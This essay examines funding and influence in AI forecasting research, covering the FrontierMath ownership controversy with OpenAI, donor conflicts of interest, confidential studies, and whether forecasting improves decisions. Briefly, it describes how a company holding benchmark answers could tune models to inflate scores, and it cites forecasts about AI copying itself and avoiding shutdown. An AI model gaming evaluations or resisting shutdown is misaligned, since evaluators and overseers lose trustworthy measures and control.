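No public evidence shows that a donor or client has changed a forecast or test score in this field. But OpenAI did control when the public learned that it had paid for a leading mathematics benchmark. Money can also shape research without anyone altering a result. A donor can decide which questions researchers ask, a client can restrict what they publish, and either can support people who already agree with them.

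### What would show each kind of influence

Donors influence which questions get studied by paying for some projects and not others. Coefficient Giving paid for Epoch AI's data-centre tracker, and analysts working on it have less time to measure, for example, what AI does for hospitals. Every figure in the tracker could be right while the field neglected other subjects. To show this kind of influence, a researcher would need to see the proposals that funders rejected, or check whether groups change subject when a funding programme closes. Research groups can also influence funders. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says one of its tournaments helped inspire Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better AI benchmarks.

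Restrictions on publishing are easier to prove because they are usually written into a contract. The best evidence would be the contract and a list of every study the group started, so outsiders could see which ones were never published.

Funders' influence is hardest to detect when they select people who already agree with them. Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, before donors funded AI Futures Project, so their funding didn't cause the opinions he expressed there. They could still have chosen to fund him because of those opinions. To test for this, somebody would have to compare the views of people who got jobs and grants with those of equally qualified people who didn't, using opinions recorded before the decision.

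### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of original, very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch AI then approached several potential funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the problems and could see the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would keep to itself. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

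Epoch AI asked for that permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and received it only shortly before OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. On the same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of the paper, but still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

The criticism came in January 2025 with *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To stop the problems leaking, Epoch AI had told the mathematicians who wrote them to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email about their work. Many of the mathematicians didn't know that an AI company would get the answers. Some commenters said contributors had joined to help warn the world about dangerous AI, and might have refused if they had known.

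Tamay Besiroglu, who was then at Epoch AI and later co-founded Mechanize, replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder. He said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming its funder. Epoch AI later clarified that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. It had told some of them, but not systematically.

Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Critics wanted this in writing, though one contributor doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI kept such a promise. A promise not to train also wouldn't stop a company that has the answers from testing many small experimental models on the problems and keeping whichever changes raise the score. OpenAI said it hadn't used the data to guide the development of o3. One defender of the benchmark thought the benefit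 of informing the world about AI progress probably outweighed the harm from any speed-up the benchmark caused.

The 50 problems with private solutions were supposed to provide an independent check, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the set was still in development. He believed OpenAI's score but couldn't yet vouch for it. Even with a finished set, the check would be rough, because a model that can solve 25% of such problems could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them by chance. The check would reveal blatant cheating but not a modest advantage.

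In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a much lower score than the earlier one. The earlier score came from a different version of the model, so the new result doesn't show that it was false. But the report does suggest that Epoch AI was willing to publish a result its client wouldn't have liked.

Epoch AI promised in its clarification to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It also changed the terms for a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. According to *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI alone owns this benchmark, and anyone may buy access to the programs that check the answers. Equal terms are an improvement, but OpenAI still had an advantage in practice because it was the only buyer by the benchmark's launch in July 2026.

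The original benchmark also had many errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*:

(135 + 12) ÷ 350 = 42%

After FrontierMath's errors were corrected, scores rose across the board and the models' rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore look like ordinary mistakes rather than favouritism. Epoch AI lists a FrontierMath data audit among its 2026 projects for OpenAI, which may be the same review. If so, OpenAI helped pay to correct a test of its own models, but competitors' models all benefited too.

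FrontierMath is a clear case of a client restricting what a research group could publish about the client's own role. OpenAI may also have influenced what Epoch AI worked on. One commenter estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million, and suspected that Epoch AI wouldn't have built it without OpenAI's money.

### Epoch AI's rules and investments

Epoch AI now says it is committed to disclosing any research sponsorship or data-access agreement with industry. If it follows this rule, it can't accept the 2024 terms again. Before taking on a client, it also asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it could publish, though it lists this as one of six questions to consider, not a strict condition.

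Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these shares will gain most in the situations where its work matters most. For example, if AI advances very fast, Epoch AI may need to hire more people while AI companies bid up salaries, and the gains would help pay them.

Epoch AI publishes research on the industry it invests in, which is a potential conflict of interest. Its funding page doesn't give the size of its holdings, but its direct financial incentive to skew its findings is probably small. If it held $2 million of shares in the industry and one of its reports raised their price by 1%, it would gain $20,000, less than a thousandth of its October 2026 grant from Coefficient Giving. It could easily reassure readers by publishing its holdings and banning trades shortly before a major report.

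The field's main donors have also invested in AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In early 2025, he and Cari Tuna moved their stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a nonprofit vehicle. Tuna says in Forbes India's *Change agents* that this was partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple plan to put any significant return into philanthropy, so they wouldn't profit personally, but they would have more to give away if Anthropic did well. Epoch AI, which depends heavily on their money, compares Anthropic's models with its competitors'.

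Jaan Tallinn, who led the same funding round and observes Anthropic's board meetings, is the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies, according to the essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. An Anthropic researcher also advises SaferAI on technical projects, including its rating method. The essay argues that this arrangement is a problem even though SaferAI has issued three downgrades, because a drug company's investor would have to disclose a similar tie. That is a good argument for disclosure, but the downgrades are some evidence that the money hasn't made SaferAI lenient.

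Conflicts like these may become more common as Anthropic's shareholders start to donate. TNW points out that money from founders, employees and company budgets comes from the same few AI companies. Anthropic has also committed $150 million to place 1,000 fellows at nonprofits. If some of them joined forecasting groups, an AI company would be paying some of the people who forecast its progress.

### Work that outsiders can't read

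FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, says it can't disclose many details of the work it does with AI companies and governments. There can be good reasons for this, since a study of how AI might help someone make a biological weapon could be useful to an attacker. FRI has also done private research on AI and cyberattacks, some of which it planned to publish.

A critic told Rosenberg that FRI's advice might have made AI companies' safety policies worse, because superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. The critic considered that absurdly low. Rosenberg replied that the work for companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and subject experts tend to agree. Outsiders can't tell who is right because they don't have the reports from that work.

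Confidentiality can also distort the public evidence when every forecast is honest. Suppose a group does ten private studies of the same risk. Five give 6% and five give 14%, so the average is 10%. If clients let the group publish all five of the low estimates but only one of the high ones, readers will see an average of:

(5 × 6% + 1 × 14%) ÷ 6 = 7.3%

Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering trials before they know the results. A forecasting group could similarly announce the subject and date of each confidential study when it begins, even if it had to withhold the client's name. Readers would then at least know how many results were missing.

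### From prediction to recommendation

When AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* in July 2026, it called the scenario "a recommendation, *not* a prediction" and said it had now tried both forecasting and planning. Many research groups do both, but the combination gives the project a new reason to prefer early dates, whoever its donors are. Its plan responds to a forecast of superintelligence in 2030, and would seem much less urgent if the forecast were 2045.

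The project publishes regular updates to its timelines, which gives readers one way to check for influence on its findings. If it moves its dates later when the data show slower progress than expected, even though this weakens the case for its plan, readers will have some reason to trust it. They can't check whether its major individual donor wanted a policy plan, because they don't know who the donor is.

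A reader named Csaba Tóth objected that the scenario assumed American leaders would adopt the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, including the idea that AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China. He thought most politicians treat the two as separate issues. Authors who share that community's assumptions could easily miss this without any prompting from a donor.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

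In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the field's donors of running a $1 billion campaign to manufacture public distrust of AI, calling them a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

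Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who maps the groups concerned with existential risk from AI and traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn. She calls these groups an "inflated ecosystem" built from the top down rather than by a grassroots movement.

Her argument is serious even if nobody is plotting and every researcher is honest. The same few donors can pay for the data, the forecasts based on it, the think tanks that cite the forecasts and the fellowships that train future officials. Warnings that seem independent may therefore share a donor as well as a dataset. Coefficient Giving, for example, is the main funder of both Epoch AI and the publication Transformer. Researchers who think the subject is overblown have no comparably large donor to fund a rival network.

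By October 2026, Weiss-Blatt's map showed $2.879 billion in funding and attributed 71% of it, about $2.04 billion, to Coefficient Giving. These figures are useful for seeing how concentrated the money is, but the total is a poor measure of spending on persuasion. The map ranged from university labs to nonprofits and blogs when Roytburg described it in 2025, so its total mixes technical research, such as work on making models follow instructions, with policy work and campaigns for strict regulation.

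Forecasters account for little of the $2.04 billion. All of Coefficient Giving's listed grants to Epoch AI, plus its two pairs of grants to FRI, come to about $64 million, or about 3%.

The Bull Moose Project, another critic, put past spending at $5.9 billion, with a further $37.8 billion pledged, according to a New York Post article quoted in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Its total is twice Weiss-Blatt's, so it must be based on a broader definition of the network, a longer period or different records, and readers can't interpret either figure without knowing what it includes.

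### The replies

Coefficient Giving told Roytburg that it saw enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks in AI, and supported nonpartisan work to manage them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, said the groups on Weiss-Blatt's map were more fragmented than Sacks suggested. He also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses rather than extinction. If donors had manufactured the public's distrust, people would presumably worry more about the dangers those donors emphasise. The polling doesn't settle the matter, since China and the United States differ in many other ways that could affect opinions of AI.

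Adelstein added that a risk doesn't become less real because some wealthy people believe in it. He is right, and the donor hardly matters for work that readers can check, such as a count of cooling towers. But few readers can check a forecast of superintelligence in 2030. They have to rely on the forecasters' judgement, so it is reasonable to ask who chose them.

The best reply is that groups with the same main donor reach different conclusions. Coefficient Giving has funded all of these:

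- Epoch AI takes no position on policy. Its staff disagree about whether advancing AI will be good for the world, and three former members founded Mechanize.
- FRI has repeatedly published forecasts much less dramatic than those common in the AI safety community. Rosenberg was surprised by how few experts expected AI to transform the world in the way that leaders of AI companies describe.
- IAPS recommends specific policies, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

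AI Futures Project, which wrote the most alarming scenario, gets its money mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the unnamed donor. This weakens the claim that Coefficient Giving pays for one message. It is weaker evidence against Weiss-Blatt's claim, because the network she describes also includes Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes.

These groups disagree about how fast AI will advance and what to do about it, but all of them treat AI as one of the most important subjects in the world. A group that decided AI was less important might struggle to renew a grant from a fund dedicated to the subject, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

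Donors who choose people with strong views may sometimes choose people who are right. Rosenberg says most forecasters have so far substantially underestimated progress in AI capabilities, so a donor who favoured people expecting faster progress may have improved the forecasts. He thinks the evidence is much less clear on how quickly people will adopt AI and how much harm it will do, and donors made many of their grants because they fear that harm.

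## Does the work improve decisions enough to justify its cost?

Even honest forecasts may not be worth what they cost, and there is little public evidence that they have changed important decisions. In the best-documented case, a forecasting tournament helped inspire a $25 million round of grants for AI benchmarks, but the funder might have made most of the same grants without it.

### The case against funding it

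*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* estimates that donors connected with effective altruism have put nearly $100 million into forecasting, and argues that this is enough to expect visible results. Its author is one of forecasting's harshest critics, but he is also very good at it. He has won tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket and ranked first on Manifold, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

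He can see such results elsewhere, and lists hundreds of millions of hens no longer in cages, about 200,000 lives saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, and AI laws that have passed or nearly passed. But he knows of hardly any cases in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Some donors practise hits-based giving, accepting many failures for the sake of a few huge successes. He argues that they have to stop paying when the successes don't come.

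He thinks the grants continued because forecasting became part of effective altruist culture and because people enjoy it. Someone who moves a prediction market from 57% to 53% can feel that they are improving the world's knowledge, but he thinks they are mostly playing a game.

The $100 million is a rough figure. He added up grants from Open Philanthropy's spreadsheets and promised a correction after the Swift Centre denied having received millions. Another commenter put AI-related forecasting at perhaps $10 million a year, but only by counting METR and *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Fund alone, however, granted $15.9 million in 2025, according to a comment in the same thread. Since that fund gave more than $50 million before it closed, $100 million from all donors is plausible, though nobody has published a full count.

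He mainly criticises forecasting that collects probabilities from many people, so his argument applies much less to Epoch AI's data or METR's tests. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed that this kind of forecasting has a poor record so far. He had changed what he worked on because he expected more from long research projects that give people new ways to think about AI.

### The reply from the Forecasting Research Institute

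Josh Rosenberg disclosed at the start of his reply that he co-founded and runs the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). The critic answered that it is hard to persuade someone whose job depends on not being persuaded. This conflict of interest is a fair reason to want outside evidence for his claims of influence, but it doesn't make them false, and he conceded a great deal.

Rosenberg wrote that the impact of forecasting research had been "far from the dream I’ve long had for it". FRI has struggled to find people who forecast AI accurately, and to fit its conditional forecasts to the choices officials face. He thinks forecasts work best alongside detailed research on the same question, but that research often doesn't exist. FRI had also recruited few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so it couldn't properly compare their accuracy with everyone else's. He said he was unsure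 whether the work would have enough impact in future.

Governments and philanthropists spend many billions of dollars on AI policy, so he thinks it is reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on better estimates. For example, economists have a lot of influence over how governments prepare for AI's effects on jobs, but some AI researchers think most economists are badly wrong. If FRI records both groups' forecasts now, governments can later see which group to trust.

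One commenter said that Rosenberg's reply depended mostly on its arguments about AI, and that forecasting should therefore compete with other AI safety work for money. Rosenberg broadly agreed, since most of FRI's funding has gone to projects connected with AI. Forecasting then has to meet a higher standard, because a donor who doesn't fund an expert panel may instead fund a research team working directly on AI safety.

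### The tournament and the benchmark grants

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, according to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. FRI asked 169 experts and superforecasters about nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, and had them try to persuade one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill and converge on good estimates, but they did not converge.

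The most concerned third of participants gave a median 7.5% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and the least concerned third gave 0.01%. But both groups expected AI to get nearly the same test scores by 2030, about 87% on MATH (a set of competition problems) and about 89% on MMLU (a broad test of knowledge). Rising scores on these tests therefore couldn't settle their disagreement.

In a follow-up project, FRI found a question that did divide the two sides. It asked whether testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI model could work out how to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The concerned group's median was 28.3% and the sceptics' was 1%. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that the concerned group has the better understanding of AI. If testers do reach that conclusion, the official should raise the 10% to:

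(10% × 28.3%) ÷ (10% × 28.3% + 90% × 1%) = 76%

If testers don't reach it by 2030, the 10% should fall only to about 7%. A high score on MATH would leave it at 10%.

In late 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents on difficult real-world tasks and could change minds in this way. It cited both of FRI's findings in its notes. Rosenberg says the funder told FRI that the tournament had played a role in the decision.

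The influence is real, but Open Philanthropy had other reasons to act. It also cited the surprisingly rapid progress of models like GPT-4, and said researchers on all sides increasingly agreed that existing benchmarks were inadequate. METR and Anthropic had already designed tests of the kind it wanted. Open Philanthropy would probably have invited similar proposals anyway, perhaps later or with less emphasis on questions people disagree about. It closed the call for proposals in July 2024 after making $25 million in grants.

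Open Philanthropy was also unusually easy for FRI to reach. It already paid for much of FRI's work, and it thanked Ezra Karger, who co-wrote FRI's first expert-panel paper, for comments on a draft of the call. It then gave FRI $100,000 through the same call to help build a benchmark of AI forecasting. Persuading an official with no ties to the field would be better evidence that forecasts can change decisions.

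### Official reports, the vice-president and careers

Rosenberg says the International AI Safety Report, Stanford's AI Index and reports from RAND cite FRI's research prominently. Anyone can check these citations, which show that people who write for governments find the forecasts worth mentioning. But there is no public example of an official who made a different decision after reading one. FRI has set itself targets for prominent citations, one of the few measures it can publish, but these targets could also encourage it to produce quotable numbers that nobody uses in decisions.

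Direct advice is more likely to change a decision. FRI has given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office, which advises the US Congress on spending, and to American and British agencies that work on AI. A Swift Centre representative said the centre was advising a British minister's team on a central part of its policy. Neither group has published what these officials planned before they received the advice, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed their plans.

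The best-known claim is that JD Vance, the American vice-president, has read *AI 2027*. He appeared to refer to it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian article that relays The Guardian. He seemed to think a pause in AI development was conceivable, but he worried that China wouldn't pause too.

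Vance's position changed most clearly almost a year later, for a more obvious reason. In April 2026, after a White House briefing, he warned the heads of AI companies that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could enable cyberattacks that local governments weren't ready for. The White House then considered formal oversight of the most advanced models, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Gokmen (2026) in *Anthropic's Mythos throws White House AI strategy into 'chaos'*. *AI 2027* may have made Vance more willing to believe the briefing, but a model that could find software flaws by itself is enough to explain his alarm. In late September he still praised cooperation with AI companies over regulation, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

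AI timelines have a clearer effect on careers. Rosenberg says 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, uses timeline forecasts in its guidance. A student who expects AGI in 2030 has a reason to skip a six-year doctorate and look for a job now, while one who expects it in 2050 can finish the degree first. Some people would have chosen differently without any forecasts, but they might not have needed forecasts from these organisations. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had also predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted.

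Some grants have probably changed too. One commenter on the critic's post thought that forecasts about cultured meat (grown from animal cells) had shifted millions of dollars to better uses, such as campaigns against cages. Another, who was working on a new assessment of the subject, doubted that the forecasts had moved opinion in the right direction. So even if a forecast clearly redirects money, someone still has to show that the new use was better.

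In the thread's most convincing everyday example, a researcher who works with the Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of study results, uses those forecasts to decide how many people an experiment needs. The expected effect size matters because detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many participants. In the researcher's data, averaging several people's forecasts cut the average squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments cut the remaining error by another 60%, leaving about 16% of the original. The forecasts arrive before the decision and directly inform it, which is much harder to arrange for a question about AGI.

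### How accurate have the forecasts been?

By September 2025, FRI knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
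| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups badly underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a 2.3% forecast of the Olympiad result is 0.95, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But these are only four questions about closely related systems, so one misjudgement about language models could explain all four errors.

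The superforecasters were too optimistic about at least one technology. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

FRI also found that neither individual forecasters nor the median of the whole group beat a simple rule that extends the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. A trend line can't estimate what a new policy would do, but on questions where it does as well as a panel, a funder has little reason to pay for one.

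The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-run risks. It is also looking for such a link in its later expert panel. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. Its stated goal was predictive accuracy, and AI Futures Project has since found that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. In a preliminary update in July 2026, the project put the figure at about 75%. At those rates, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months and 16 months respectively.

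The scenario has a superhuman programmer arriving in April 2027, two years after publication. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the programmer would arrive in about May 2028, and at 75% in about December 2027. The ratio could easily change, since the scenario speeds up once AI starts to automate research. The project also graded its own predictions, and an outside grader might choose different ones or weigh them differently.

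In an update that Antena 3 reported in January 2026, the project moved its forecast for AI that programs autonomously to the early 2030s and its date for superintelligence to 2034. Those dates made its warnings less urgent, so publishing them counts in the project's favour. By July, *AI 2040* was using 2030 as its date for superintelligence. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the forecast seems to have moved later and then earlier.

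The critic thinks *AI 2027* will discredit warnings about AI when its more dramatic predictions fail. In one of the scenario's endings, robots fill large parts of the ocean by early 2030. Lifland shares the worry, but says readers have so far mostly judged the scenario by whether events are moving in its direction. Readers may become less patient if the largest changes are years late.

### Why accuracy and usefulness differ

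Suppose a ministry can spend $10 million on safeguards that would certainly prevent a $100 million loss. It should buy them if the chance of the loss is above 10%. Say the true chance is 12%. A forecast of 8% is four points too low, and it leads the ministry to do nothing, which costs $2 million more on average than buying the safeguards. A forecast of 60% is 48 points too high but leads to the right decision.

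The tournament's benchmark forecasts were useful to Open Philanthropy even though they were inaccurate. Participants expected scores on MATH and MMLU to rise much more slowly than they did. But the forecasts also showed that people who disagreed about extinction expected the same scores, which led Open Philanthropy to pay for different tests.

Greater accuracy can also fail to change decisions. A staff member at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, said that no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 65% than on one of 63%. Investment firms may be an exception. He had investigated a grant for a forecasting team at a security think tank, and almost everyone he interviewed treated good forecasts as a side effect and cared more about the process, which requires people to ask precise questions, expose their disagreements and explain their reasoning.

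This is a sensible reason to fund forecasting inside an institution, but a weaker one for funding a public website or an expert panel whose members never meet the officials they hope to inform. It also makes success harder to measure, because a forecasting team could improve a think tank's discussions without making unusually accurate forecasts.

### What would the grants have to achieve?

Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025) records $10.08 million over three years, or $3.36 million a year. To break even, FRI's work has to add at least that much value each year to the decisions it informs. For decisions about spending:

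Improvement needed = yearly cost of the forecasts ÷ yearly spending they inform

For example, a 0.34% improvement means that $1,000 spent with the forecasts does as much good as $1,003.40 spent without them. The table shows how much the answer depends on which spending decisions the forecasts influence.

| Yearly spending informed | Improvement needed if the forecasts affect all of it | Improvement needed if they affect a tenth of it |
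|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.34% | 3.4% |
| $157 million | 2.1% | 21% |
| $50 million | 6.7% | 67% |

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team gave the $157 million in 2025. The figure is included only to indicate the scale, and nobody has shown that FRI's forecasts inform all of that giving.

The required improvement looks tiny if we count every organisation that has shown interest in forecasts, whether or not it would use them. The researcher from the Social Science Prediction Platform was confident that interested governments and other bodies together spend more than $100 billion a year, in which case FRI would need to improve their spending by only 0.003%. But the same researcher expected the vast majority of them to do nothing substantive with the forecasts.

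The benchmark call is a more concrete example. If the tournament made $25 million of grants 13% more valuable, the gain would cover one year of FRI's current funding. That is possible if the tournament led Open Philanthropy to choose much better tests, but unlikely if it mainly added evidence for a plan the funder already had.

The calculation assumes that the $3.36 million would otherwise have done as much good per dollar as the spending that FRI's work informs. If the donor could have done twice as much good with it elsewhere, every percentage in the table would double. The true cost is also higher, because FRI has other grants and officials spend time reading its work.

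The work can also have benefits other than better spending, such as preventing deaths. GovAI's illustrative model of bioterrorism gave about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. If FRI's advice led companies to adopt safeguards that prevented one in a thousand of those deaths, it would save 12 lives a year at a cost of $280,000 each, not counting the cost of the safeguards.

A small project can justify its cost with a much smaller improvement in decisions. Lifland spent 18 hours setting up a 2026 survey of AI forecasts and guessed that others spent a combined 20 to 60 hours on it. At Forethought's average cost of about $176 an hour, that time would cost between $6,700 and $13,700. He still called the decision to run the survey borderline.

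To replace these guesses with real numbers, funders would need to record four things for each decision:

- how much money, or what other outcome, was at stake
- what the decision-maker planned to do before seeing the forecast
- what they did after seeing it
- how the results compared with what the original plan would probably have achieved

A grantmaker could start by asking its own programme officers to write down how they would divide $50 million, read the forecasts, and then revise their amounts. If they moved $5 million, the forecasts would have affected a tenth of the money. Reviewers who didn't know which version came first could judge which was better. FRI could also let an independent auditor read the confidential cases that it now shares mainly with its funders.

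A randomised trial would give better evidence, and the Social Science Prediction Platform researcher is planning one on how forecasts affect decisions. A funder could run a trial on its AI grants by giving an expert panel's forecasts to half of its programme officers, chosen at random. The other half should get a trend line or an $8 AI forecast rather than nothing, because the funder could use either of those if it stopped paying for the panel.
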